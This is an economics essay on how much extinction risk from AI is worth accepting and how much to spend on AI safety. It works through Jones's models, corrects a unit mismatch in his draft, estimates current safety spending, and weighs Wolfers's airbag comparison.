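So far the calculation has counted extinction only as lost output. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Applying the same multiple to the world's annual consumption of about $83 trillion gives a value of about $15,000 trillion for everyone now alive, four times the present value of the output they would produce.

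If only output is counted, a gain of $2,000 trillion would justify a 35 percent risk of losing everything, and a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by a full percentage point to break even. Counting lives this way as well reduces the justified risk to 12 percent and the break-even reduction to about a third of a percentage point.

Measuring the gain in dollars also doesn't account for how much less an extra dollar matters to people who are already rich. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) calculates what risk people should accept if AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but might first kill everyone. The answer depends on curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (see the section on present value). People accept a 33 percent risk at a curvature of 1 (log utility), but 2 percent or less at a curvature of 2 or 3.

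A simplified version of the problem shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, and that AI brings 10 percent growth but also a 1 percent risk of extinction every year until people switch it off. Once they do, consumption stays where it is. With log utility, a person's welfare per year is

6 + ln(c)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Another year of AI adds 0.1 to this and puts 1 percent of it at risk. It is worth continuing until welfare reaches 10, because 1 percent of 10 is 0.1. By then ln(c) is 4, so people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the risks of those years add up to 33 percent.

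At a curvature of 2, welfare per year is

7 − 1/c

which is also 6 today but can never exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of being alive. People now stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. This is a little above Jones's figure but far below the 33 percent for log utility.

The choice between these numbers depends partly on what the money could buy. Jones argues that people who already live well need more years of life rather than a fourth television. SIEPR's article on the paper adds that people in poor countries might accept a higher risk than Americans would, because extra income matters more to them. However, companies and governments in rich countries mostly make the decision.

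The prospect of a longer life makes people with high curvature much more tolerant of risk. Jones finds that at a curvature of 3, people would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for AI that halves ordinary death rates. A short calculation gives the same number. If people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discount future years by 1 percent, their remaining life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50.

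This result makes delay harder to justify. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives. Amodei makes a similar point in his September essay, where he describes his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Many of those who die in any year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would lower the required reduction in risk.

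The comparison also assumes that a death is equally bad whether one person dies or everyone does. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about their own survival, but for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, extinction is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century.

### How much to spend if AI is coming anyway

Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The paper begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of Americans. The country gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by shutting down economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid-19 was.

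Jones admits that few people regard the 4 percent as the ideal response, but his reasoning does not depend on the pandemic. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes in 10 or 20 years, spreading that amount over the years before then would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

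Money only helps if it reduces the risk, so Jones builds a model that includes its effectiveness. People divide their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as they spend more. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which has a value V after the period of danger and βV from today's perspective. The best amount satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

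The left side is the welfare people give up by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the drop in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Another dollar of safety spending is worth more than it costs until spending reaches the best amount, and worth less than it costs beyond that.

With s for the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

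Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first uses values meant to be cautious: an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a value of life of 180 years of consumption. Their product is 1.8 percent of output.

The full model gives a much larger answer. In its baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year of GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, and people care only about themselves. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

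| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
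| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Very effective spending lowers the best amount slightly, because people can buy most of the available safety for less.

Most of the increase from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes from assuming that safety spending is more effective. The baseline elasticity is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious value of 0.01. Jones has no data on this elasticity, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending improves safety.

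To allow for such uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. Raising the maximum risk from 2 to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7 percent.

In a third of the main simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies two numbers. The first is the fraction of removable risk that ten years of GDP would remove if spending stayed as effective as the first dollars. The second is the amount people would pay to remove all of that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, no spending is worthwhile. In the baseline, the product is 5 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall to 0.6 if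 spending were one-fifth as effective, and it would also be below 1 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

The zeros partly reflect how Jones averages. Each simulation calculates what people would spend if they knew exactly how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it. Real governments have to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to reality, so a one-in-three chance that spending is useless justifies spending less, but not cutting spending to zero.

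### A problem with the 15.8 percent

The baseline result conflicts with another number in Jones's March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.6 years of GDP, but in the draft's calculations, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. People in the model therefore spend more than twice what complete success would be worth to them.

A mismatch in units seems to be the cause. In the model, people spend for one ten-year period, but the draft measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times as valuable relative to the cost. A simple check supports this explanation. In the baseline, spending a year of GDP, or $85,000 per American, lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than the amount spent.

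Measuring both in ten-year periods changes the conclusion for low risks. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend on safety is zero until the initial risk reaches about 2.4 percent. It is 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. The median estimate of the risk in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was also 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The averages from the simulations would need a similar correction, so they apply to risks roughly ten times as high as those Jones assumed.

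Jones's case for large spending therefore still holds for someone who accepts the researchers' estimates, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and spending is as ineffective as the baseline assumes. The cautious 1.8 percent is best read as a total for the decade, which for the world is about $2 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

### What people would pay, can pay and can usefully spend

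Willingness to pay can exceed what people have. If every American paid $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, the total would be $34 trillion, slightly more than the country produces in a year. A family of four would owe $400,000. Spread over 20 years, the total would come to $1.7 trillion a year, about a third of current federal tax revenue. A country could afford that in an emergency, as the United States did for a shorter period during the pandemic, but few governments would try it for a danger that many voters doubt.

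Useful spending probably has a much lower limit. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, spending $300 billion in a year would take 300,000 researchers. A field that started with 3,000 and doubled every year would need almost seven years to reach that size. Chips may also be scarce, and some of a very large budget would raise the pay of people already in the field.

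Delay has no such limit, since waiting takes no extra researchers. But a worldwide delay of one week costs about $1.1 trillion in the running example, as much as spending 1 percent of world output on safety for a year. If more money could speed up useful safety work, it makes sense to fund that work before delaying. Delay becomes the better choice when the remaining work can't go any faster, such as watching how a new model behaves over several months of use.

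Actual safety spending is hard to add up because companies rarely separate it from their other research. Charities gave very roughly $100 million a year in safety grants in 2023 and 2024, and probably give more now. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical employees to safety work gives some idea of what a large company considers a major effort. Even at $5 million each, including computing power, a hundred people would cost $0.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the revenue the company was earning in mid-2026. The company's total safety spending is higher because it already had safety teams.

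A generous upper estimate of the industry's safety spending is $50 billion a year. It assumes that 5 percent of the roughly $1 trillion companies invest in AI goes to safety, the same share of computing power that Gan assumed labs devote to safety research. This is less than 0.05 percent of world output and a quarter of the $200 billion that follows from Jones's cautious numbers. Actual spending is probably much lower.

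At such low levels of spending, an extra $10 billion doesn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. At the usual $10 million per life, it is worth as much as 1,000 American lives, and saving that many out of 340 million requires lowering the risk of extinction by only 0.0003 percentage points. A field's first projects are also likely to be its best. Jones's model understates this because the effectiveness of spending in it declines only slowly from the first dollar. So one can doubt that 8 or 16 percent of GDP would be well spent and still think that current spending should rise several times over.

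### Airbags and the price of a life

In a September 2026 newsletter post, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* (*Behind Every Number is a Person*), the economist Justin Wolfers sums up Jones's argument for a wider audience with a comparison to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, and "nobody calls airbags a war on driving". Wolfers concludes from Jones's work that spending 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety, more than $300 billion, would be a cautious choice.

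Readers have drawn very different spending figures from the same paper. Joshua Gans, an economist who is less worried about extinction, describes it as supporting $100 billion, and also 5 percent of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion. Such a wide range is unsurprising, since the result depends so much on how effective the spending is.

The airbag comparison is weakest on effectiveness. Engineers can count crashes with and without airbags, so they know roughly how many lives each dollar saves. For AI safety, we can only calculate how much the spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Spending $300 billion is worthwhile if it saves the equivalent of 30,000 lives, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, a year of spending at 1 percent of GDP lowers the risk by only 0.0035 points. If the initial risk is 5 percent,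 the reduction is five times as large and the spending is worthwhile.

Wolfers's producer also told him that a car drives the same with or without an airbag, and that AI safety might not be as harmless. Some safety measures, such as better security for model weights, are like an airbag. A test that delays a release by three months is more like a lower speed limit, and its cost should be counted as part of the cost of delay.

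The initial risk is just as uncertain. Survey answers are opinions about an event that has never happened, and the people who answer may have chosen the field because they find AI unusually important. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. He thinks it depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. His view supports safety spending because it implies that most of the risk can be removed, whereas Jones assumes in his baseline that only half can be.

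Another objection is that the $10 million figure may not apply to large risks, because agencies derive it from small ones, for example from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because people value each remaining dollar of consumption more as they give up more of it. But the model can't show whether a figure based on individual deaths also applies to everyone dying at once. People might pay more to prevent extinction because it would also kill their children and destroy everything they hoped to leave behind.

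The figure is also American, which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, see as less of a difficulty than it appears. They argue that governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide on road safety and pollution limits, and that applying it consistently to catastrophes would justify much more spending on prevention for the sake of people alive today. This argument doesn't require longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant future generations should strongly influence present decisions. Shulman and Thornley think such a policy would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one based on longtermist principles, and that voters are far more likely to support it. Longtermists could then argue separately for projects that do little for the present generation.

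A calculation that counts only Americans leaves out about 96 percent of the people who would benefit from safer AI. Every other government has the same reason to count only its own citizens, so even careful cost-benefit analysis in each country would produce too little safety for the world. But American safety spending can't remove risks from AI that other countries build unless those countries adopt the results.

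In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers thinks the country should become "a little more comfortable" with investors losing money if safety rules slow AI down, because they have put in trillions of dollars while the possible benefits and harms run to quadrillions or quintillions. At $10 million per life, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion and those of everyone on Earth about $80 quadrillion, so reaching a quintillion requires counting people who have not been born.
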